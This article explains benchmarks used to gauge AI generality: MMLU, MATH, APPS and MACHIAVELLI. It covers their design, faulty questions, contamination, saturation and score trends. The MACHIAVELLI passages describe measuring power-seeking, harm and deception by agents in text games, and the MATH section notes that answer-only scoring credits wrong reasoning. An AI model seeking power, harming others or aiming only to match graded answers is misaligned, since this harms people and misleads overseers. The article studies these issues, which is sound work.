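# Benchmarks for coding, mathematics, knowledge and power-seeking as interim measures of AI generality

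## Generality, benchmarks and the four tests in outline

The generality of an AI system is the range of different tasks it can do competently. There is no agreed way to measure it, so researchers, forecasters and regulators use scores on a few benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, as interim evidence of how general AI systems have become. Four of these benchmarks cover quite different areas. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) tests academic and professional knowledge, MATH tests competition mathematics, APPS (the Automated Programming Progress Standard) tests programming, and MACHIAVELLI measures power-seeking and harmful conduct in text-based games.

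### Breadth and depth

*Position: Levels of AGI…* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) uses a grid to separate a system's performance from its generality. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the paper's term for a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks.) Performance, or depth, is how the system compares with people on a given task. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen level of performance. A pocket calculator has high performance but little generality, because it beats every human at arithmetic and can do nothing else. A chatbot is much broader, since it can attempt almost anything a person can put into words, though it may do much of it badly.

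| Level | Threshold | Narrow example | General example, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | none | calculator software | crowd work with humans in the loop |
| 1. Emerging | equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
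| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5. Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English prose is compared with that of people who read and write English fluently. To earn a general rating, a system must reach the threshold on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. The chatbots of 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging because they were weaker in mathematics and factual accuracy.

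Breadth in this scheme always depends on the performance threshold, so lowering the threshold makes the same system count as more general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models already were AGI, since they could discuss a vast range of topics and perform a similarly vast range of tasks. Morris and colleagues agreed that breadth was crucial but rejected the conclusion, because they argued that a model that can write code or do mathematics only unreliably should not yet be credited with those tasks.

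Morris and colleagues chose not to propose a benchmark for placing systems in their grid. They instead listed what anyone building one would have to settle: which tasks to include, what share of them a system must master, and whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. They guessed that the required share would be very high but below 100%, since individual people have uneven abilities too. They also noted that a critic can show that a system falls short of a level by finding some tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot, but testers trying to show that it has reached the level would have to keep inventing new tasks until the remaining failures were too unusual to matter.

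Burden (2024) points out in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that users can combine tasks at will, for example by asking for the solution to an equation as a poem in Latin. Each new way in which tasks can vary multiplies the number of possible cases. Ten variants along each of three dimensions give a thousand cases, and ten along each of six give a million. No test covers them all, so every benchmark is a sample, usually from a narrow range of cases.

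### What a benchmark consists of

A benchmark works much like a standardised examination. CeSIA's *Benchmarks*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, gives the example of MNIST, a 1998 set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Every team used the same images, so when one reported 95% accuracy and another 98%, everyone knew what the difference meant.

Besides the tasks, a benchmark needs a scoring rule and two reference points that give the score a meaning. One is the chance level, the score that random answering or random play would get. MMLU offers four options per question, so blind guessing scores 25%, and a model that scores 30% knows very little. MATH requires a written-out answer, so a blind guess scores almost nothing. MACHIAVELLI reports scores relative to chance. According to *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an agent that picks actions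 at random scores 100 for power and for harm, so a score of 150 means 50% more than the random agent.

The human baseline is often the least reliable part of a benchmark, and "human level" can mean very different scores on the same test. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced MMLU, reports that unspecialised crowd workers answered 34.5% of the questions correctly and estimates that experts would answer about 89.8% correctly. The expert figure uses real examination results where they existed and educated guesses elsewhere. For *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues gave six university students 20 problems to solve in an hour without a calculator. The students scored between 40% and 90%.

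A score also depends on the harness, the software that supplies a model with prompts, tools and memory during a test. Even a small change to the harness can change the score. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored about 37.7% on MMLU when the prompt held only the question, and 43.9% on the same questions when a few worked examples came first.

### Saturation, contamination and construct validity

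A benchmark is saturated when leading systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Top models passed the human baseline on GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, in about a year, and on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, in about the same time. A saturated score does not necessarily show mastery. Burden notes that two systems that both score 99% may still differ in ability, because a test with too few hard questions cannot measure the difference.

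Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data, which lets the model score by recall. Popular benchmarks are prone to it because people discuss their questions all over the internet. CeSIA illustrates the gap between recall and skill with the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter of a message by a fixed number of places. GPT-4, a model from 2023, could handle shifts of 3 or 5, which are common in online examples, but tended to fail at a shift of 67. The procedure is the same, and in a 26-letter alphabet a shift of 67 is equivalent to a shift of 15. This example involves familiar shifts rather than leaked benchmark questions, but leaked questions create the same gap.

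Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. Burden gives the example of a dog taking a written intelligence test. The test may work well for people, but the dog's score of zero would mostly reflect its inability to read, not a lack of intelligence. With AI systems, a test can also overstate ability. A medical licensing exam may be a decent sign of clinical competence in a person who has attended medical school, but a much weaker sign in a system that has been trained on medical textbooks and has never treated a patient. This problem remains even when the questions have not leaked and scores are well below the maximum. It is also the problem that bears most directly on generality, because hardly anyone cares about MMLU questions except as evidence of broader ability.

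### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a system can do when it tries, and a propensity is what it tends to do when several actions are open to it. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in nearly the same words in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, and add that the European Union's code of practice for AI points evaluators towards propensities as well.

Neither quality can be observed directly. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. A test records only performance, so a failure may mean that the system lacks the capability or that something else prevented it from succeeding. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is very good at assigning staff to jobs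 but has a bias about gender or age. The bias leads it to produce poor rosters, and more skill would not fix this, because the system could already produce the best ones when those factors are absent.

The difference also shows in the mathematics. Item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that models how test-takers fare on individual questions, commonly gives the probability of success as

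P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the test-taker's capability, b the difficulty of the question, a the sharpness of the change from failure to success, and σ an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More capability never hurts. For propensities, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves:

P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, b₁ and b₂ are the lower and upper limits of the band in which success is likely, and A scales the peak of the curve. Their final version also sharpens the curve for narrow bands. If b₂ goes to infinity, the second factor drops out, leaving the capability formula. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which pay $10, $15 and $5 on average. An overly cautious test-taker takes the first option and an overly reckless one takes the third, so success requires a willingness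 to take risks that is between theirs.

MMLU, MATH and APPS measure capability, and a higher score is better on all three. MACHIAVELLI mainly measures propensity, by recording which actions an agent picks in games where some of the choices are harmful. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, therefore cites the benchmark as evidence of an "empirical tendency" in goal-seeking agents. MACHIAVELLI's power score has no obvious best value, because power there includes money and social influence, and an agent presumably needs some of each to get anything done.

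MACHIAVELLI also measures something closer to capability, because its games award points for reaching goals. CeSIA's textbook even describes it as a test of "Machiavellian capabilities". Romero-Alvarado and colleagues warn that propensity tests, including MACHIAVELLI, often mix tendency with ability when the situations vary in difficulty. An agent too weak to follow the plot may gather little power because it plays badly, so its low score is poor evidence of restraint.

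### Why specific tests became stand-ins

People who write about AI progress sometimes call tests like these "modality-specific benchmarks". In machine learning, a modality is normally an input channel such as text, images or sound, but here it means a domain of task, such as coding or mathematics. All four tests use the same input channel, text. The MATH dataset gives any necessary figures as drawing code, and the APPS team removed problems that depended on pictures. In the MMLU paper, Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged that people learn many important concepts mainly through images, sound and physical interaction, and said that benchmarks should change once models could handle such inputs.

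They say they used multiple choice because free-form writing is hard to grade and has no standard metric. Ease of grading also matters in the other papers. A program can mark MATH because every problem has one final answer in a fixed place. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) observe in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* that good evaluation of generated text usually needs human judges, which takes time and money, whereas a computer can run a program and check its output. They call APPS a "proxy" for tracking the ability to write code.

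Easy marking makes a test repeatable. Anyone can run it on a new model the week it appears, and the same questions given to a model in 2020 can be given to one in 2026. Forecasters can then plot the scores over time, as they need to do. A panel of experts who spent a month with each new system would probably learn more, but their verdicts would be hard to compare from year to year, and nobody has agreed on what such a panel should ask. Kathy McKeown, who studies natural language processing at Columbia University, said in Communications of the ACM's *How Do You Measure AI?* that companies mostly judge generative AI with a suite of task-specific benchmarks. The same article points out that the companies evaluate their own models.

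Some researchers look across many benchmarks for a general capability factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in models' scores. This reduces the reliance on any one test but does not remove the selection effect, because the benchmarks included are still largely the ones that were easy to mark. Morris and colleagues had this in mind when they asked for tasks that people value in the real world, and warned that this might mean giving up metrics chosen because they are easy to automate. The argument for using benchmarks as stand-ins for generality is mostly convenience. That is a respectable reason, since in most years the alternative was no measurement at all, but it gives no grounds to expect that easy-to-mark tasks are typical of the rest.

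### The four tests side by side

| Test | Year | Kind of task | What counts as success | What is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | Four-option questions in 57 academic and professional subjects | Choosing the correct option | Answers in the model's own words; images, sound, physical tasks |
| MATH | 2021 | 12,500 problems from high-school competitions | A final answer that matches the key, after allowance for formatting | The quality of the reasoning; proofs; research mathematics |
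| APPS | 2021 | 10,000 programming problems stated in ordinary English | Strict accuracy: the share of problems for which the program passes every test case. A milder score averages the share of cases passed | Languages other than Python; work on large existing programs |
| MACHIAVELLI | 2023 | 134 text games in which the agent picks from a list of actions | No single measure: game points on one side; power, harm to others and ethical violations on the other | Actions that are not on the list; real consequences |

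Dan Hendrycks and Steven Basart are co-authors of all four papers. Hendrycks was at the University of California, Berkeley, for the MMLU, MATH and APPS papers, as first author of the first two and joint first author of the third. He is listed last on the MACHIAVELLI paper, whose first author is Alexander Pan. The overlap may explain some of the similarities among the tests, such as their reliance on text and automatic scoring. It also means that the tests are not independent attempts to capture what matters in AI systems, so agreement among their scores will not reveal something important that all four fail to measure.

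## MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects

MMLU is the oldest of the four tests and arguably the best measure of breadth, because its 57 subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law. Leading models now score above 90%. These scores are hard to interpret because they can reflect good guesses and prior exposure to the questions as well as knowledge, and some of the official answers are wrong.

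### How the test works

Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free online sources. Many are practice questions for exams such as the Graduate Record Examination, taken by applicants to American graduate schools, and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Others come from undergraduate courses or from material for readers of Oxford University Press books. Some subjects appear at more than one level. For example, High School Psychology has questions like those in an exam for American school pupils, while Professional Psychology draws on practice questions for people entering the profession.

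Hendrycks and colleagues collected 15,908 questions. Five per subject serve as worked examples, 1,540 are for tuning a model's settings, and 14,079 make up the test, which has at least 100 questions in every subject.

The prompt begins with a line announcing multiple-choice questions about the subject. It then gives up to five example questions with answers, followed by the real question, its four options and the word "Answer:". This method, called few-shot prompting, shows the model what to do without retraining it. GPT-3 continues a text by assigning a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and took the highest as the model's answer, so the model gives no explanation and cannot leave a question blank.

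The headline score is the share of all test questions that the model gets right, so subjects with more questions count for more. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) lists 14,042 test questions, slightly fewer than the original paper. Professional Law has 1,534 questions and abstract algebra has 100, so law counts about 15 times as much. Ten subjects have only 100 questions each, including college mathematics, medical genetics and computer security. A model that guessed at random in all ten and got everything else right would still score about 94.7%. The 57 separate subject scores are a better measure of breadth, but people usually cite the single average.

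### The first results and the climb to saturation

In 2020 the three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored about 25%, no better than chance. The largest, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), scored 43.9%. UnifiedQA scored 48.9% with only 11 billion parameters. Its developers had trained it on other sets of questions and answers, and this practice with the format, or with answering questions generally, seems to have made up for its smaller size.

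GPT-3's results were very uneven. It scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry. It also did better on college medicine (47.4%) and college mathematics (35.0%) than on elementary mathematics (29.9%), which a student would normally find easiest. Nine of its ten weakest subjects involved mathematics or calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that the model learned facts more easily than procedures. It could correctly complete a list of the order of arithmetic operations, but it gave (1 + 1) × 2 as 3.

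OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, and scores hardly moved for more than a year afterwards. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024) reported that most of the leading models of early and mid-2024 scored 86% or 87%. OpenAI's next model, GPT-4o, gained about one point on MMLU but more than ten on MATH. MMLU was close to saturation, so its scores alone would have wrongly suggested that progress had stalled.

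*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading models had passed 90% on MMLU by January 2025, above the rough estimate of 89.8% for human experts. Researchers comparing the best models have since moved on to harder tests. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026), a study of how models respond to unfamiliar inputs, describes the original MMLU as increasingly too easy for them and starts from its successor instead.

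### Recall, reasoning and skill at multiple choice

Some MMLU questions need only recall. One asks how many chromosomes all human somatic cells contain. The answer is 46, but GPT-3 chose 23 with 97.5% confidence, which would have been right for the number of pairs. Other questions take a few steps of reasoning. In one, 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps, and the model has to work out how many daps equal 42 baps. (The answer is 40.)

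Wang and colleagues provide indirect evidence about how much MMLU tests reasoning as well as knowledge. They compared direct answers with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before choosing an option. Writing out the reasoning should help if a test requires a lot of it.

| Model | MMLU, direct | MMLU, with reasoning | MMLU-Pro, direct | MMLU-Pro, with reasoning |
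|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2% | 88.7% | 53.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.7% | 86.5% | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.6% | 62.7% | 31.5% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 66.0% | 62.4% | 27.0% | 33.7% |

Chain-of-thought prompting made almost no difference to the two strong models' MMLU scores and lowered the two small models' scores. The strong models had little room for improvement, so their results alone would be weak evidence about what MMLU measures. But Llama-3-8B had plenty of room, and it lost 3.9 points on MMLU while gaining 3.9 on MMLU-Pro. This is fairly good evidence that MMLU mostly measures what a model can recall without reasoning step by step.

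The format also hands out marks for nothing. Suppose that a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. With four options its expected score S is

S = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (S − 0.25)/0.75.

By this formula, GPT-3's 43.9% corresponds to knowing about 25% of the answers, and GPT-4's 86.4% to about 82%. Guessing therefore inflates weak models' scores more than strong models' scores. But real guessing isn't blind. A model that can rule out two options has an even chance on the question without knowing the answer, and would not earn those marks if it had to write the answer itself. Wang and colleagues conjecture that models also exploit shortcuts in the wording of the options.

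### Faulty questions and the ceiling

Fourteen experts working with Gema and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen questions in each of the 57 subjects, tracing them to their original sources where they could. They estimate that 6.49% of all questions in the test are faulty.

Virology was by far the worst subject. Of the 100 questions, 57 were faulty, including 33 that had the wrong answer marked as correct. The official answer to one question about preventing Ebola outbreaks was to send the American army to West Africa. Logical fallacies (26 faulty questions) and college chemistry (25) came next. Some chemistry questions were copied incorrectly, so that part of the question became option A and option D was lost. An econometrics question referred to an "equation 16" that was missing. The experts found no faults in nine subjects, including philosophy and college physics.

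Professional Law accounts for roughly 30% of all the faulty questions in the test, compared with about 10% for virology. Its fault rate, 18%, was lower than virology's, but it has many more questions.

These faults limit how high an honest score can go. A quick estimate treats all 6.5% as questions on which even a perfect model has only a one-in-four chance of matching the official answer:

0.935 + 0.065 × 0.25 ≈ 0.951, or about 95%.

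The audit's detailed figures allow a better calculation, because only 1.42% of the questions have a wrong answer in the key. A perfect model would always be marked wrong on those, since it would choose the right option. The chances in the last column below are assumptions.

| Fault | Share of questions | Perfect model's chance of matching the key |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% | between 1/4 and 1 |
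| Unclear options | 0.44% | between 1/4 and 1 |
| No correct option | 0.62% | 1/4 |
| More than one correct option | 1.54% | 1/2, if two are correct |
| Wrong option marked correct | 1.42% | 0 |

A perfect model would get the 93.51% of questions that are sound right, plus some of the flawed ones. This puts the expected ceiling between 95.2% and 97.3%, depending on how often the model could work out what the unclear questions meant. A score of 98% or 99% would therefore be suspicious, because the most likely way for a model to match wrong answers in the key is to have seen them.

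If one model scores 91% and another 93%, the gap is probably repeatable. With about 14,000 questions, luck in the choice of questions shifts a score near 90% by only about half a point either way. But the gap may have nothing to do with knowledge, since the two models could do equally well on the sound questions and differ only on the faulty ones. There are enough faulty questions to produce a gap three times as large.

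Gema and colleagues also report that removing faulty questions changed the ranking of models, sometimes dramatically. In virology, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model rose from 16th place to joint first, but only 43 questions remained, and a single question separated joint first from fifth. In human sexuality, GPT-4's score fell from 91% to 43%. Removing the 17% of questions that were faulty cannot explain so large a fall, so something else must have changed between the two measurements, perhaps the way the software read the answers. The audit is strong evidence that the test has many errors, but weaker evidence that removing them changes the rankings.

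### Contamination, option order and prompt wording

In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 had memorised any of the questions. If it had, it should have predicted their wording unusually well and also answered them unusually accurately. Across subjects, however, the predictability of the wording and the accuracy of the answers were negatively correlated, at −0.43 without worked examples and −0.56 with them. The researchers added that most questions came from documents or websites that put the answers on a separate page. This is evidence against memorisation by GPT-3, but it doesn't cover later models, whose developers could collect training data after the test itself had gone online.

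Gema and colleagues found a hint that later models had memorised answers. In professional law and formal logic, some models matched the official answers at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. Memorisation would explain this, but the types of fault might too. Of the faulty questions, 11 of the 18 in law and 9 of the 13 in formal logic had more than one correct option, and a competent model would match the official answer on many of those without having seen it. With so few questions, the evidence for either explanation is weak.

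The order of the options can also affect a model's score, because some models may tend to choose a particular letter when they are unsure. They then gain or lose marks depending on how often that letter is correct. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes to the prompt and the scoring method substantially reordered the MMLU leaderboard.

Models' MMLU scores typically varied by 4 to 5 percentage points across 24 different but reasonable prompts, and by 10.98 in the worst case. Hendrycks and colleagues found that removing an end-of-text marker from UnifiedQA's input lowered its score by several points. Sensitivity to prompts is probably a bigger problem than the faulty questions when comparing leading models, because two laboratories that test their own models with their own prompts could get scores a few points apart for equally good systems.

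### MMLU-Pro

Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro in 2024 to widen the gaps between leading models' scores again. They gave MMLU to eight small models and removed every question that more than four answered correctly, which cut 5,886 of 13,937 questions, or 42%. They then added harder science and engineering problems from other collections and used GPT-4 Turbo to write more wrong options, bringing most questions up to ten answer options. Human experts reviewed the results and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to help find options marked wrong that were actually right. They found 1,953 of these in the questions taken from MMLU alone. The finished test has 12,032 questions in 14 broad subjects.

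Models scored 16 to 33 percentage points lower on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, than on MMLU. GPT-4o's score dropped from 88.7% to 72.6%, and its lead over GPT-4 Turbo grew from about one or two points to nine. Changing the wording of the prompt also had less effect, typically moving scores by around 2 points and at most by 3.74.

The lower odds of guessing correctly among ten options explain little of the fall. By the formula above, a score of 88.7% with four options corresponds to knowing about 85% of the answers, and a model with that much knowledge would score about 86% with ten options. Guessing therefore accounts for roughly 2 of GPT-4o's 16 lost points. The rest must come from harder questions and from wrong options that are more tempting or harder to eliminate. Small models also lost points because the filter removed questions that such models could answer. The score of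 Gemma-7B, one of the eight models used in the filter, fell by almost 29 points.

The filter also changed the mix of subjects, removing 60% of the business questions and 57% of the history questions but only 16% of the mathematics questions. The new questions then shifted the test further towards calculation, and 93% of the engineering questions come from a single website of worked problems. When experts examined 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes, they attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge and 12% to calculation errors. MMLU-Pro tests reasoning better than MMLU does, partly because it has a narrower spread of subjects.

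Gema and colleagues say that some of MMLU's faulty questions remain in MMLU-Pro. As models have improved, researchers have begun to make MMLU-Pro harder too. *Farther the Shift* describes a variant called MMLU-Robust, which adds more wrong options to MMLU-Pro's ten answer choices.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Phan and colleagues instead commissioned new questions for Humanity's Last Exam, a project of the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Dan Hendrycks is among the senior authors. Nearly 1,000 specialists from 50 countries contributed, attracted by a $500,000 prize fund and the offer of co-authorship. The test has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. Test-takers must say, for example, how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports and which syllables are closed in a verse of a Hebrew psalm.

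About 24% of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options. The rest require a short exact answer, which makes guessing much less useful. Contributors had to write questions that a quick internet search would not solve, and the organisers keep a private set of questions to detect models that have only learned the public ones.

A question also reached human reviewers only if the leading models of the day failed to answer it correctly. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, sent about 13,000 questions to expert review and kept 2,500. The first scores were therefore low largely by design, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%, and its o3-mini, which could not process images, scored 13.4% on the text-only questions. The models also often gave wrong answers with high stated confidence.

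Selecting questions that models fail also selects questions whose official answer is wrong, because models are marked as failing those too. Suppose 5 of 100 submissions have wrong answers and models solve 80 of the 95 sound ones. The filter discards those 80 and leaves 20, a quarter of them faulty. Expert reviewers then have to catch the faulty ones, in subjects that few people are competent to check. Phan and colleagues cite a July 2025 audit by the research organisation FutureHouse whose title puts the share of chemistry and biology answers that are "likely wrong" at about 30%. If that is roughly right, scores in those subjects will level off well below 100%, and much lower than on MMLU.

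Scores have kept rising so far. *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning, gives about 25.4% for xAI's Grok-4, and *Watson & Holmes* (2026), which compares human and machine reasoning, reported in February that the top model on the public leaderboard had about 38%. By September 2026 the leading score was 61.4%. Some of these figures may come from the full test and others from the text-only part, so small differences between them mean little, but the upward trend is clear. Phan and colleagues had thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, which the 38% leaderboard figure suggests was somewhat too early.

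Humanity's Last Exam covers many subjects but is weighted toward mathematics. According to *ReThinker*, mathematics makes up 45% of the text-only questions, while computer science and biology with medicine make up about 10% each. A model that improved only at mathematics could therefore gain many points. Phan and colleagues, who introduced the test, wrote that a high score would not by itself suggest artificial general intelligence, because the test consists of closed academic problems and no open-ended research.

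### Breadth of subjects and breadth of ability

A low MMLU score is quite good evidence that a system is narrow. A chess program or a pocket calculator cannot score far above the 25% expected from guessing, and neither can a language model that knows only medicine, since most of the questions are about other subjects. A low score in a single subject is also quite good evidence of a specific gap. Hendrycks and colleagues discovered GPT-3's trouble with elementary arithmetic this way.

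MMLU is much weaker evidence that a system is general, although forecasters have used a 90% score as one of their markers for general AI. In one sense, all 57 subjects involve the same task, reading a short English text and picking one of four options. A model can answer every question in Professional Law without interviewing a client or noticing a missing page in a contract. These questions are also based on American law, often without indicating it, and Gema and colleagues noticed a similar Western slant in several other subjects.

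Models that score well on MMLU tend to score well on other tests, so MMLU scores may still help to predict abilities that the test doesn't measure. But as with the medical licensing exam, this inference is riskier for a model than for a person. Someone who has qualified in law, medicine and accounting could probably learn another subject, whereas a language model learns all 57 from the same enormous body of text, which probably covers other subjects too. MMLU doesn't test whether a model can learn more than a handful of worked examples can convey, so even a perfect score wouldn't show how the model would cope with a subject that nobody had yet written about.

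## MATH, competition problems with one final answer

MATH, which Hendrycks and colleagues released in March 2021, comes closer than MMLU to testing whether a model can work out an answer it has never seen, because a model can score well on MMLU largely by recalling facts. The best score on MATH rose from 6.9% to over 90% in less than four years, and professional forecasters badly underestimated the first part of the rise. Some models had memorised many of the questions, but leading models have also done well on new problems. It is much less clear that getting better at mathematics makes a model better at other things.

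### Problems, levels and marking

The problems come from American competitions such as the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the harder American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Hendrycks and colleagues split them into 7,500 for training models and 5,000 for testing them. The seven subjects are prealgebra, algebra, intermediate algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, and precalculus. In one problem, the task is to find how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from a red one, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones. There are six pairs of different colours and one yellow pair, so the answer is 7.

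Each problem has a difficulty level from 1 to 5. The first few questions of the AMC 8, a competition for younger pupils, are often level 1, and AIME questions are level 5. The levels are relative to the subject, so a level-5 problem in prealgebra may be easier than a level-3 problem in precalculus.

A model has to put its final answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box, and a program compares the contents of the box with the official answer. The program ignores spaces, accepts answers with or without units, and treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number. Nothing outside the box affects the score, so a correct answer gets full credit even if the reasoning behind it is nonsense.

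### A wrong derivation that scores in full

One problem in the MATH paper concerns two positive numbers a and b, with a > b and ab = 8. It asks for the smallest possible value of (a² + b²)/(a − b). Since ab = 8,

a² + b² = (a − b)² + 2ab = (a − b)² + 16.

If t = a − b, the expression becomes t + 16/t. The average of two positive numbers is never less than the square root of their product, so t + 16/t is at least 2√16 = 8. It equals 8 when t = 4, which gives a = 2√3 + 2 and b = 2√3 − 2, so the answer is 8.

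GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, also answered 8. Its solution began with a valid inequality, √((a² + b²)/2) ≥ (a + b)/2, but replaced the 2 under the root with a − b. The altered inequality is false at the minimum, where its left side is about 2.8 and its right side about 3.5. A few steps later, the solution set s²/2 + 2s², where s = a + b, equal to 8, but at the minimum this expression equals 120. The solution got full marks because its boxed answer was 8.

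In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens with Minerva, a Google model for mathematics. They read solutions to 100 MATH problems, 20 at each level, and estimated that 8% of the model's correct answers came from faulty or incomplete reasoning, with rates below 5% at level 1 and 30% at level 5. These figures are rough because there were so few solutions per level, but they suggest that a score on the hardest problems overstates a model's reasoning more than the overall score does.

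### The first scores

The models in the MATH paper scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. The best was a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on millions of practice exercises and then on MATH's own training problems. The largest GPT-3 scored 5.2% with only eight example problems and answers in its prompt. A smaller GPT-2 got only about 40% right even when given the whole official solution except for the final answer.

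A fifteenfold increase in GPT-2's size raised its score on MATH only from 5.4% to 6.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that, if this trend continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, while GPT-3 had fewer than 10¹². They concluded that real progress would probably require new algorithms.

The lowest of the six human scores, 40%, came from a computer science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics. The highest, 90%, came from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose only mistakes were in arithmetic. Four of the six had co-written the paper, and each person answered only 20 problems, so one mistake lowered a score by five percentage points. The 90% is therefore a poor estimate of the best a human could do, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that an expert with enough time could in theory score 100%.

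### What raised the scores

Minerva made the first big jump in MATH scores, in June 2022. To build it, Lewkowycz and colleagues further trained PaLM, a general language model, on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. They trained three sizes of the model, which makes it possible to separate some of the causes of the jump.

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, majority vote |
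|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The mathematical text mattered more than size. The smallest Minerva beat a version of PaLM that was nearly 70 times larger.

Minerva also wrote out its reasoning before giving an answer. In 2021, doing this had lowered GPT-2's score from 6.9% to 5.3%, and Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that early mistakes led to errors in the rest of the solution. Written reasoning probably helps only when a model gets most individual steps right. The table doesn't show how much written reasoning contributed to Minerva's scores.

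Majority voting added another 17 points for the largest model. The researchers had it solve each problem 64 times and took the most common final answer. This works because wrong attempts usually produce many different answers, so the right answer can be the most common even when most attempts fail. If a model finds the right answer 30% of the time and no wrong answer appears more than 10% of the time, then in 64 attempts the right answer should appear about 19 times and each wrong answer at most about 6 times.

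The next cause was reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the version commonly used for mathematics. The model attempts a problem, a program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and training makes the rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. MATH is scored in almost exactly the same way. Because a program can check the final answers, MATH is easy both to score and to train for, and a developer can improve a model's answers this way without anyone checking its arguments.

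OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. *System 2 thinking in OpenAI's o1-preview model* (2024), an independent test on a Dutch school-leaving exam, quotes OpenAI's results on the 2024 AIME. The earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, and o1 solved 74% in a single attempt. Voting among 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

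By February 2025, the best reasoning models were scoring above 90% on MATH, according to *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). On 279 level-5 problems, GPT-4o scored 67% and o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, scored 94%, but these models may differ in more than their use of reinforcement learning. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison, in which a single model from Alibaba's Qwen family rose from 60.4% to 87.8% on MATH-500 after reinforcement learning. MATH-500 is a subset of 500 MATH problems that takes less compute to run than the full test, and evaluations such as *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) use it to measure mathematical ability.

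### A forecast that was wrong by three years

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the MATH paper, announced forecasts he had commissioned through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The best MATH score was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022, 21% a year later, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected such fast progress. Minerva's score of 50.3% was published on 30 June 2022, about three years before the forecasters expected a score that high.

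The prizes were small, at roughly $20 per person for each yearly question, and the platform limited how uncertain a forecast could be. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to predict the 2026 score, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt recalls that he and the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress.

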